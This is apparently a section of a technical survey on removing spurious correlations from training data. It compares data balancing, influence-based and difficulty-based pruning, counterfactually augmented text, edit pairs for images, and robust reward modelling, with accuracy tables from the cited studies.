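Standard training looks unusually good here because the researchers tuned every method, including when to stop training, for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Without those labels, the balanced models lost about 10 points on average. Baselines vary so much between studies (other researchers got below 60% on Waterbirds) that each method is best compared with standard training in the same study.

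Balancing the labels alone can lower worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, it fell from 61.3% to 51.2%, perhaps because random deletion can remove most of an already small group.

Balancing barely helped on MultiNLI. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the correlation is weak overall, but removing it required discarding 96% of the data. A method that kept all the pairs and gave more weight to whichever group currently had the highest loss reached 78.0%.

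The study did not report average accuracy. In experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, subsampling more than doubled average error on CelebA, but whether average accuracy rises or falls can depend on how the average weights the groups. For example, in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) balanced the Waterbirds groups with sampling weights instead of deleting examples. Accuracy over the whole test set rose from 85.8% to 92.3%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 85.8%. If we weight the same group accuracies by each group's share of the training set, the average instead falls from 97.0% to 95.3%. These results come from a single training run.

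Kumar also tried to find the groups without labels by blurring each training photograph and checking whether the trained network's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the birds on the wrong background and 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Balancing with these inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%.

### Removing the examples that do the harm

Balancing deletes examples from the large groups at random, including some that may do no harm. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, instead estimated how much each training example helps or hurts the groups where the model does badly. They approximated the model's confidence in the right answer for a validation example as a sum of contributions, one from each training example. They estimated these from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

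Averaging the contributions over a group g gives τ(g, i), the effect of training example i on that group. Each training example then gets the score

A(i) = Σ exp(loss of g) × τ(g, i) / Σ exp(loss of g)

where both sums run over the groups. Groups with a higher loss count for more. For example, with losses of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A training example that contributes −0.1 to the first group and +0.5 to the second scores about −0.03, even though it helps the second group much more than it hurts the first. The method deletes every example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

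This requires group labels for the validation set but not for the training set. A variant needs no group labels. It finds validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual parts of the training data and treats them as a group.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Balanced groups | Influence | Influence, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
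| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

On the age task, the method removed less than half as many examples as balancing did. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 9 points, while balancing raised it by less than one, probably because balancing removed useful examples. Jain and colleagues argue that their method can preserve accuracy on data with the original group proportions, but this table covers only the worst group.

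In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that a very small number of examples can create a shortcut. They worked with the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and measured each image's difficulty by how far a network's prediction was from the true label early in training. They drew a line through 100 images of one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. When images from another class had the line, the trained network almost never mistook them for the marked class if the 100 marked training images were the easiest, but almost always did if they were the hardest.

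A network can classify an easy image by its core features, so the line adds little. With a hard image, the line is the simplest way to reduce the training error. Networks trained with the line on easy images relied on it at first, but not later in training.

The result was similar for text. The researchers removed every pair with a negation word from the MultiNLI training data, added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions that remained, and tested the model on other pairs ending in "never". Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% with no such examples in training, 55.2% when the 100 were the easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when they were the hardest.

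One remedy is to delete the hardest examples among those that fit the spurious correlation. Average accuracy here weights each group by its share of the original training data.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Hard examples removed | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

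On MultiNLI, the method raised worst-group accuracy by ten points and lowered average accuracy by less than two. The tradeoff was worse on Waterbirds, where retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced groups gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy, 90.2%, with an average of 97.0%. The researchers also pruned a substantial share of the data, trying 20% to 33% on MultiNLI and 25% to 75% on Waterbirds. They equalised the two Waterbirds classes as well, which alone discards more than half of the dataset because only 1,113 of the 4,795 birds are water birds.

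### Whether to remove easy or hard examples

AFLite deletes the easiest examples, and Mulchandani and Kim delete some of the hardest. Both can work because which examples are hard depends on how strong the spurious feature is. In Waterbirds, the background makes most examples easy, and the hard ones are mostly exceptions, such as water birds on land. Deleting the hardest examples from the whole dataset would remove the photographs that contradict the correlation between bird and background. Mulchandani and Kim therefore need group labels in such datasets to delete hard examples only from the groups that fit the correlation.

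A weaker spurious feature hardly affects how difficult an example is. In one test, a network had to tell men from women, and only men wore glasses in the training photographs. The photographs of men with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard. Deleting the hardest photographs of each sex improved accuracy on women with glasses and required no labels for glasses.

Selection by difficulty is also used to save computation by training on a small, informative part of a dataset, called a coreset. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined the side effects of this on ten datasets with known spurious features. The table shows worst-group accuracy for five of them after training on 40% of the data, selected with the same kind of difficulty score that Mulchandani and Kim used.

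| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (photographs with spurious backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Hard examples include more exceptions to the spurious correlation, so keeping them weakens it, but that did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst group. The usual order reversed on CelebA, where keeping the easiest examples gave the best result.

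Keeping the hardest examples helped only when the coreset exceeded roughly 10% of the data for Waterbirds and 40% for MetaShift and CivilComments. In smaller coresets it often did worse than random selection, even though the spurious correlation was at its weakest. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of group balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues built small coresets with equal group sizes. Choosing the hardest examples within each group still gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random.

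This is probably because the hardest examples include wrong labels and images too odd to teach the model anything general. Leaving out the hardest 3% prevented the worst failures in very small coresets. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) had found a similar dependence on size for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dropping the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy when the researchers discarded 60% of the data, but not when they discarded 50%.

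In very small coresets, easy examples usually gave higher average accuracy than hard ones, but lower worst-group accuracy than a random selection. Someone who checked only the average would not notice that the exceptions had almost disappeared from the training data. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

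### The cost of a smaller dataset

One objection to all these methods is that they discard information along with the spurious correlation. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that removing Waterbirds training examples at random barely lowered average accuracy at first but substantially lowered worst-group accuracy. A method that deletes data therefore has to make up for this loss before it can improve worst-group accuracy.

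Filtering the training data with AFLite raised accuracy on HANS but lowered it on images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested a large image network on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult. The network scored 10.4% when trained on the filtered images, 8.5% when trained on a random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on all of ImageNet. Choosing the images with AFLite helped a little, but having fewer of them lowered accuracy far more. Le Bras and colleagues point out that RoBERTa had already learned from a large amount of other text, while the image network had no comparable pretraining. This may explain why the language model could manage with a third of the data.

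Removing examples may reduce average accuracy only slightly, because many datasets are highly redundant. RoBERTa lost only about four points on SNLI when trained on a random sixth of the pairs. But this is weak evidence about accuracy on rare groups, which have few examples to begin with.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use a max-margin analysis to explain how discarding examples can restore the symmetry between groups. Training picks one particular classifier from those that fit the data, and extra examples from a large group can move that classifier in the wrong direction. Classical learning theory seems to rule out any benefit from discarding examples because it bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits all the training data, which is not the one training picks. With fewer examples, more classifiers fit, so that bound can only get looser. The analysis doesn't justify deletion in general,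 because the benefit disappears for data without tails.

The most practical response is to delete fewer, better-chosen examples. On MultiNLI, choosing examples by influence and removing hard examples both gave a worst-group accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% to 69% for balancing. But one method requires training 100 extra models, and the other needs a group label for every training example.

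### Examples that lack the cue and examples that contradict it

Deleting examples works best before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether it also works afterwards, on networks that had already learned a spurious pattern. The researchers deleted every example containing the pattern and continued training on the rest for 70 epochs (passes through the data), the same length as the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. The remaining examples lacked the pattern, so nothing in them showed that it was misleading.

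Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, compared the two kinds of example directly. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a faint 4 by 4 pixel marker in the corner of every automobile image. To measure the network's sensitivity to the shortcut, they added the marker to 9,000 test images of other classes. This changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for the network before it had seen the marker. Its accuracy on automobiles was 48.3%.

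They then trained the network for five more epochs with a small set of additional images. Half were automobiles without the marker. The other half were correctly labeled images of other classes with the marker, which contradict the rule that the marker means "automobile". The matched control used the same images and labels but left out the marker.

| Additional images | Fall in sensitivity, counterexamples | Fall in sensitivity, matched control |
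|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 |

With 50 images, the counterexamples reduced sensitivity from 0.335 to about 0.101, while the control reduced it to about 0.248. Adding more counterexamples reduced sensitivity further, but adding more images without the marker did not. Fifty randomly chosen images gave about the same improvement as the control, so the control's improvement probably came from the extra training itself. The same updates did no evident harm to networks that had never learned the shortcut, and none lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

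Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with the 50 images that included counterexamples. This increase is harder to attribute to the counterexamples, because Zhang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the control, which contained the same unmarked automobiles. The network can learn from those automobiles that an automobile need not have the marker, which alone could account for much of the improvement. The difference in sensitivity is better evidence for counterexamples, although it comes from one artificial marker that the researchers already knew about.

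## Rewritten reviews and sentence pairs: counterfactually augmented data

The researchers could easily make counterexamples to the marker in the automobile images because they had added the marker themselves. A film review contains hundreds of words, and nobody has a list of those that predict its verdict only by accident. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided the need for a list by having people edit the core features instead. An editor who turns a negative review into a positive one with as few changes as possible leaves the accidental words in place, so they appear under both labels. Counterfactually augmented data combine the original texts with their edited copies.

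### How the edits work

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from IMDb, a film website, half positive and half negative. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to reverse the verdict, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8, but kept the words about sport. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept 1,707 pairs of reviews for training and 488 for testing.

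Suppose the word "horror" appears in 60 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. If each of these 80 reviews gets a rewritten copy that keeps the word but has the opposite label, "horror" appears in 80 negative and 80 positive reviews and no longer predicts either label. Nobody has to identify the word as spurious beforehand. Linear classifiers trained only on the original reviews gave large weights to "horror", "romantic", "script" and even "will", but these words stopped being predictive in the combined data.

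The researchers deleted the edited words from the training reviews to test how well the unedited words alone predict sentiment. The remaining text could have come from either a positive or a negative review, but three of the five models they trained on it still classified 58% to 60% of ordinary reviews correctly. The other two did no better than chance.

The second task was natural language inference, with pairs from SNLI. Workers changed each pair's label by rewriting one sentence and keeping the other. For example, "Students are indoors" follows from "Students are inside of a lecture hall", and a worker produced a contradiction by moving the students to a soccer field. Workers edited each sentence separately for each of the two other labels, which gave four edited pairs for every original. The same second sentence then occurs with all three labels, so it no longer indicates the label by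 itself. An older type of text network that saw only the second sentence scored 60.2% when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs and 44.0% when trained on the same number of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7%.

### Accuracy on original and revised texts

The table shows two of the five models for film reviews. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and BERT is a pretrained language model from 2018.

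| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

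The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, where the unchanged words are associated with the wrong sentiment. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because its pretraining text included cases where such associations don't hold.

The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which have the same number of reviews. Using edited copies instead of more originals lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 percentage points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, and raised it for the other three models. With 488 test reviews, each score has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so augmentation had no clear effect on accuracy on original reviews. Accuracy on revised reviews rose much more, by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT.

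Accuracy on original examples fell more for sentence pairs than for reviews. BERT scored 77.8% on original pairs after training on 8,300 of them, and 73.5% after training on 8,300 original and edited pairs combined. On pairs whose first sentence had been edited, its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.6%.

However, testing on revised texts favours a model trained on revised texts, because the same pool of workers wrote both sets under the same instructions. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so the editing left traces. Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues tested the five models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, and training on augmented data beat training on the same number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

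Some of the largest gains shrank when the researchers later repeated the tests with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. One simple word-count classifier gained 4.3 points on Amazon reviews instead of 15.7. BERT still gained 3.3 points on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp.

### Why noise moves weight between features

The later tests come from *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), which also proposes a theory of why the edits work. The theory uses linear regression with one core feature and one spurious feature, which the paper calls causal and non-causal. A hidden common cause affects both features, but only the core feature affects the label. If the core feature is measured perfectly, regression gives the spurious feature no weight, but noise in that measurement causes it to give the spurious feature some weight.

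The formulas are short if every effect has strength 1 and every source of variation has variance 1. With noise of variance n on the core feature, the weights are

core feature: 3 / (3 + 2n)

spurious feature: n / (3 + 2n)

Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. At n = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at n = 3 both are 1/3. As the noise grows without limit, they approach 0 and 0.5. This is the noisy-core explanation again, the same mechanism by which the exam results made a student's group informative.

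Noise on the spurious feature has the opposite effect if the core feature is already noisy. At n = 1, adding noise of variance 5 to the spurious feature raises the core feature's weight from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the spurious feature's weight from 0.2 to 0.05. If the core feature is measured perfectly, the added noise makes no difference because the spurious feature's weight is already zero.

In this theory, editors change the core feature directly, so each text appears once with a positive verdict and once with a negative one, whatever the hidden common cause was. The spurious feature is then unrelated to both the core feature and the label, so its weight is zero however noisy the core feature is. Although words on a page are not noisy measurements, Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the text imperfectly, which has a similar effect. They acknowledge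 that the analogy is speculative.

It does make a testable prediction: if the words that editors changed are the core features, replacing them with random words in the training reviews should reduce accuracy more on text from other sources than on film reviews. Replacing the words that editors left alone should do relatively less harm on text from other sources, and might even help. The researchers tested both kinds of replacement. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the words of one kind were replaced.

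| Words replaced | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by editors | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| Left alone by editors | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM results are good evidence for the theory. Both kinds of word contributed about equally to accuracy on film reviews, but only the marked words helped on Yelp. BERT's results support only the weaker prediction, since replacing unmarked words still lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points. Some of those words may have been core features that the editors did not need to change, and inserting random words also makes the text less like the sentences BERT was pretrained on.

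The researchers repeated the test with words selected automatically, based on either a network's attention to them or their influence on its output. The pattern did not appear, which suggests that human editors identify something these methods miss. On sentence pairs, replacing marked words lowered BERT's accuracy by about 20 points on the original source and by 21 to 32 points on other sources. Replacing unmarked words lowered it by 6 points and 2 to 6 points, respectively. This comparison is less fair because the researchers used only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these had more marked than unmarked words.

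### No advantage over ordinary sentence pairs

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited sentence pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals. They then tested each version on MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from ten other sources.

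Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 unedited pairs worked just as well. A minimal edit repeats most of the original text, so it adds less variety than a new example. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Editing a pair also takes about as long as writing a new one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data.

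On one test, augmentation made RoBERTa less robust to negation, a spurious feature already known to affect this dataset. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which introduces a negation without changing the answer. RoBERTa did worse on it after training on the augmented set than after training on the ordinary pairs, or even on the 1,700 originals without the thousands of edited examples.

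These results are compatible with the gains on Amazon and Yelp, which concern a different task. A review's verdict depends heavily on words of praise and blame, which an editor can hardly avoid changing. The relation between two sentences can depend on a verb, a number, a place or a single "not", and an editor needs to change only one of them.

### Core features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as a spurious feature would, and the model learns to ignore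 the number.

They proved that this can happen in a linear model, and a version with three features shows how. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a fixed strength, plus random noise of variance 1. The two core features, r1 and r2, have strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. The spurious feature, s, has a strength of 1 in the training data. An edit reverses the label's contribution to the features the editor changes and leaves the other features as they were.

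With unlimited training data, least squares gives the following weights and accuracies. The last three columns differ in how s relates to the label at test time.

| Features edited | Weight on r1 | Weight on r2 | Weight on s | Accuracy, s as in training | Accuracy, s uninformative | Accuracy, s reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| r1 only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
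| r1 and r2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Editing both core features, r1 and r2, removes all reliance on the spurious feature s. It lowers accuracy by 8 points while s still predicts the label, as expected under the noisy-core explanation. Editing only r1 removes reliance on both s and r2. The resulting model is less accurate than one trained without edits unless s becomes actively misleading.

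Whether incomplete edits help when s is uninformative depends on a, the squared strength of the edited core features as a share of the total for all core features. Joshi and He measured error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the model with complete edits. Under their assumptions, this error is 1/6 without edits and

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with incomplete edits. Here a is 0.25, so incomplete edits raise the error from 0.17 to 0.30. They are harmful whenever a is below 0.5. The paper gives a threshold of 0.767 because its proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features. The correction makes incomplete edits look less harmful but does not affect the main argument.

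Joshi and He then sorted real edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words, and changing numbers or negations. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited copies, all with the same type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. However, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 67.8% on pairs with a replaced word and from 69.3% to 55.0% on pairs with a changed negation. (The negation test had only 80 examples.)

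Training on one type of edit did not always harm accuracy on the others. Training on replacements of longer phrases, a broad category that overlaps with the others, carried over fairly well to other types of edit. On a set of yes/no questions about short passages, training on replaced words improved accuracy on all the other types tested. Harm also became rare on SNLI when edited pairs made up only 10% of a training set of 7,000, presumably because the unedited core features still helped predict the labels of the ordinary pairs.

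With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. Adding more edited data from the same collection did not have the same benefit. Augmentation beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, and ordinary data did better above that. Augmentation also helped less when models had better pretraining. In one comparison on MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with augmentation and 59.7% without, a negligible difference, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without.

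Their results also explain the failure Huang and colleagues found. Editors often created contradictions by adding a negation, the same habit that had left annotation artefacts in the original data. Augmentation therefore further increased the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with augmented data. The edits also strengthened the association between shared words and entailment.

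### Training constraints and machine-written edits

One response is to keep the edited data but change the training. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, added two penalties to the loss. The first, Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation, treats the original and augmented data as two environments and penalises the model if rescaling its outputs would lower the loss in either. This should favour features that work in both, including core features that the editors missed. The second penalises differences between a text and its edited copy in the part of their internal representations that does not affect the predicted label.

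The penalties raised average accuracy on other sources by 1.0 to 3.6 points. With human edits, BERT improved from 89.0% to 90.1% on reviews, and RoBERTa improved from 71.0% to 72.7% on sentence pairs. But BERT's accuracy on the original film reviews fell from 88.9% to 84.7%, a larger change than its gain on other sources. RoBERTa's 1.7-point gain is less than half the 3.8 points by which ordinary data beat augmentation in Joshi and He's comparison, although the two experiments used different training settings.

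Another response is to have language models write the edits, which makes variety easier to produce, although automatic edits can contain errors, such as failing to change the label. Early attempts worked poorly. Kaushik and colleagues tried four programs that rewrite a text's sentiment. On Amazon reviews, both the SVM and BERT did worse when trained on the resulting data than on the same number of ordinary film reviews. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement of minimal changes and let a language model rewrite reviews more freely. This improved sentiment classification both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and in some settings it beat human edits. Looser edits add the linguistic variety that Huang and colleagues had found lacking, but they also change more words unrelated to the verdict.

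### Editing the spurious feature instead

Edits can also keep the label and change the spurious feature. This avoids the problem of unedited core features, but someone must first find the spurious features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, each written as a small program that returns true or false. The method keeps the patterns that predict a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. Another language model then removes the pattern from individual examples without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

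The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests on MultiNLI, and that RoBERTa relied on six. One of the patterns most strongly correlated with a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of that label by ten, but neither model relied on it. The researchers checked 100 of the edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured shift can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

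Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to define groups for retraining rather than training on the edited texts. The best method for BERT gave less weight to examples that could be predicted from the patterns alone. It raised accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, from 52.4% to 65.0%, while lowering MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. For toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Their method can find only shortcuts that a short program can express, which excludes shortcuts such as a topic or a style.

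For images, *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same bird on land and on water. The method subtracts one image's internal representation in a pretrained network from the other's, rather than adding the pairs as ordinary training examples. Across many pairs, the differences are largest along a few directions, which should represent the background. The method removes these directions from every image's representation and then trains a linear classifier on what remains.

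Real pairs are imperfect, since two photographs of a bird may also differ in pose. A simpler method penalises the classifier whenever its output differs within a pair, which also discourages the use of any core features that vary. Bai and colleagues remove only the directions in which the pairs differ most. They proved that the error in estimating these directions shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs.

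On Waterbirds, 240 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, compared with 66.8% for the penalty. On the coloured digits, where shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time, 256 pairs raised accuracy with reversed colours from 17.0% to 67.9%. The gain was much smaller when training already used group labels. On Waterbirds, a method that focuses on the worst group improved from 79.8% to 81.9%.

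Pairs also helped less when they covered only some of the spurious features. In a dataset of cars where both the background and a nearby object were spurious, worst-group accuracy was 20.4% without pairs. With 256 pairs, it reached 56.7% if they varied only the background, 43.8% if they varied only the object, and 71.9% if half varied the background and half varied the object.

### Pairs for reward models

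Some of the newest work applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. If the better answers tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the language model then learns to write longer or more formatted answers.

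*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds two kinds of answer pairs to the training data. To make the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Working through a list of qualities directly addresses the incomplete edits that Joshi and He described.

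The other pairs train the reward model to ignore spurious features. The researchers place two existing answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie. For example, two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so the model should not prefer the longer one. Nobody has to specify which features, such as length or formatting, are spurious.

The table shows how often reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, picked the better answer on the RewardBench benchmark. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

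| Training | Average | Ordinary chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome had the best average in all six combinations of base model and training format, although RRM did better on the difficult chat questions in three of them. Every version with tie pairs beat the version with only rewritten answers, so teaching the model what to ignore contributed to the gain. Crome also averaged 85.2%, against 82.5% for RRM, when the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, so the improvement does not depend entirely on having a very strong model write them.

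The gains also extended to choosing answers. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write 32 answers to each question and used each reward model to pick one. GPT-4, as judge, preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Crome was still quite sensitive to wording. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% when the researchers paraphrased the benchmark or added irrelevant text, slightly less than RRM's 21.5%.

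### How augmentation differs from deletion

A model trained without a feature gets no evidence that the feature is unreliable, which is why the image network trained on black backgrounds did badly on images with scenery. With edited pairs, "horror" stays in both versions of a review while the sentiment label changes, so the model can learn that the word does not determine the label. It can then classify new reviews without anyone having to find and remove the word first.

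Deletion affects only the features a researcher chooses, plus any others the removal damages. Label-changing edits, by contrast, remove the predictive value of every feature the editors leave unchanged, so they can neutralise spurious features nobody has noticed as well as core features nobody thought to edit.

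## Removing one of several shortcuts

Most datasets contain spurious features that no one has thought to remove, and a model may rely on several at once. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that correcting for one shortcut can make a model less accurate on images where another shortcut misleads it. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi worked out when this happens in a simple linear model and tested the result on image networks.

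### Cars with two misleading clues

Li and colleagues built a dataset named UrbanCars by pasting cars onto street or country scenes and adding another object on the right of each image. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The added object is also urban (a fire hydrant or a stop sign) or rural (a cow or a horse). In training, the background and the added object each independently match the car 95% of the time. Neither matches the car in only 0.25% of images, or 20 of the 8,000 reported in the paper's supplement.

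They trained a ResNet50 in the standard way and also on data balanced by subsampling. The last three columns below are calculated from the accuracy gaps in their results.

| Training data | In-distribution | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
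| Balanced by both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds stopped them from misleading the model but lowered accuracy on cars with the wrong object by 30 percentage points. Balancing the objects lowered accuracy on cars on the wrong background by even more. The smaller training set explains some of this, since balancing by background leaves only about 800 images. But a method that kept all the images and gave more weight to the group with the highest loss had the same side effect. When it used only background labels, accuracy on cars with the wrong object was 69.1%.

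Accuracy on images where both shortcuts were misleading rose in every case. Worst-group accuracy alone would therefore have shown an improvement and hidden the side effect, so Li and colleagues reported a separate gap for each shortcut. Balancing the data on both shortcuts avoided the side effect, but it left about 80 training images and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 26 points.

Methods that infer the groups without labels had the same problem. Many train a network briefly and treat whatever it has learned as the shortcut. After one pass through UrbanCars, a standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One such method, EIIL, narrowed the background gap from 15.3 points to 4.2 with the network from the first pass, but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 24.7. With the network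 from the second pass, it narrowed the object gap to 6.8 but widened the background gap to 21.5.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many of the training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. The validation photographs of cartons have no such watermark, and a ResNet50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, was also more accurate on cartons with the watermark. Some of the carton pictures in a public collection used to train versions of CLIP have watermarks too.

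They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet50 on images edited to weaken one shortcut. Repainting the images to disrupt texture made the network less dependent on texture, but the accuracy gain from the watermark on cartons rose from 30 points to 36. Editing the backgrounds had the same side effect. This evidence is weak because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so six points is three images. The main evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect comes from UrbanCars, where the changes are far larger.

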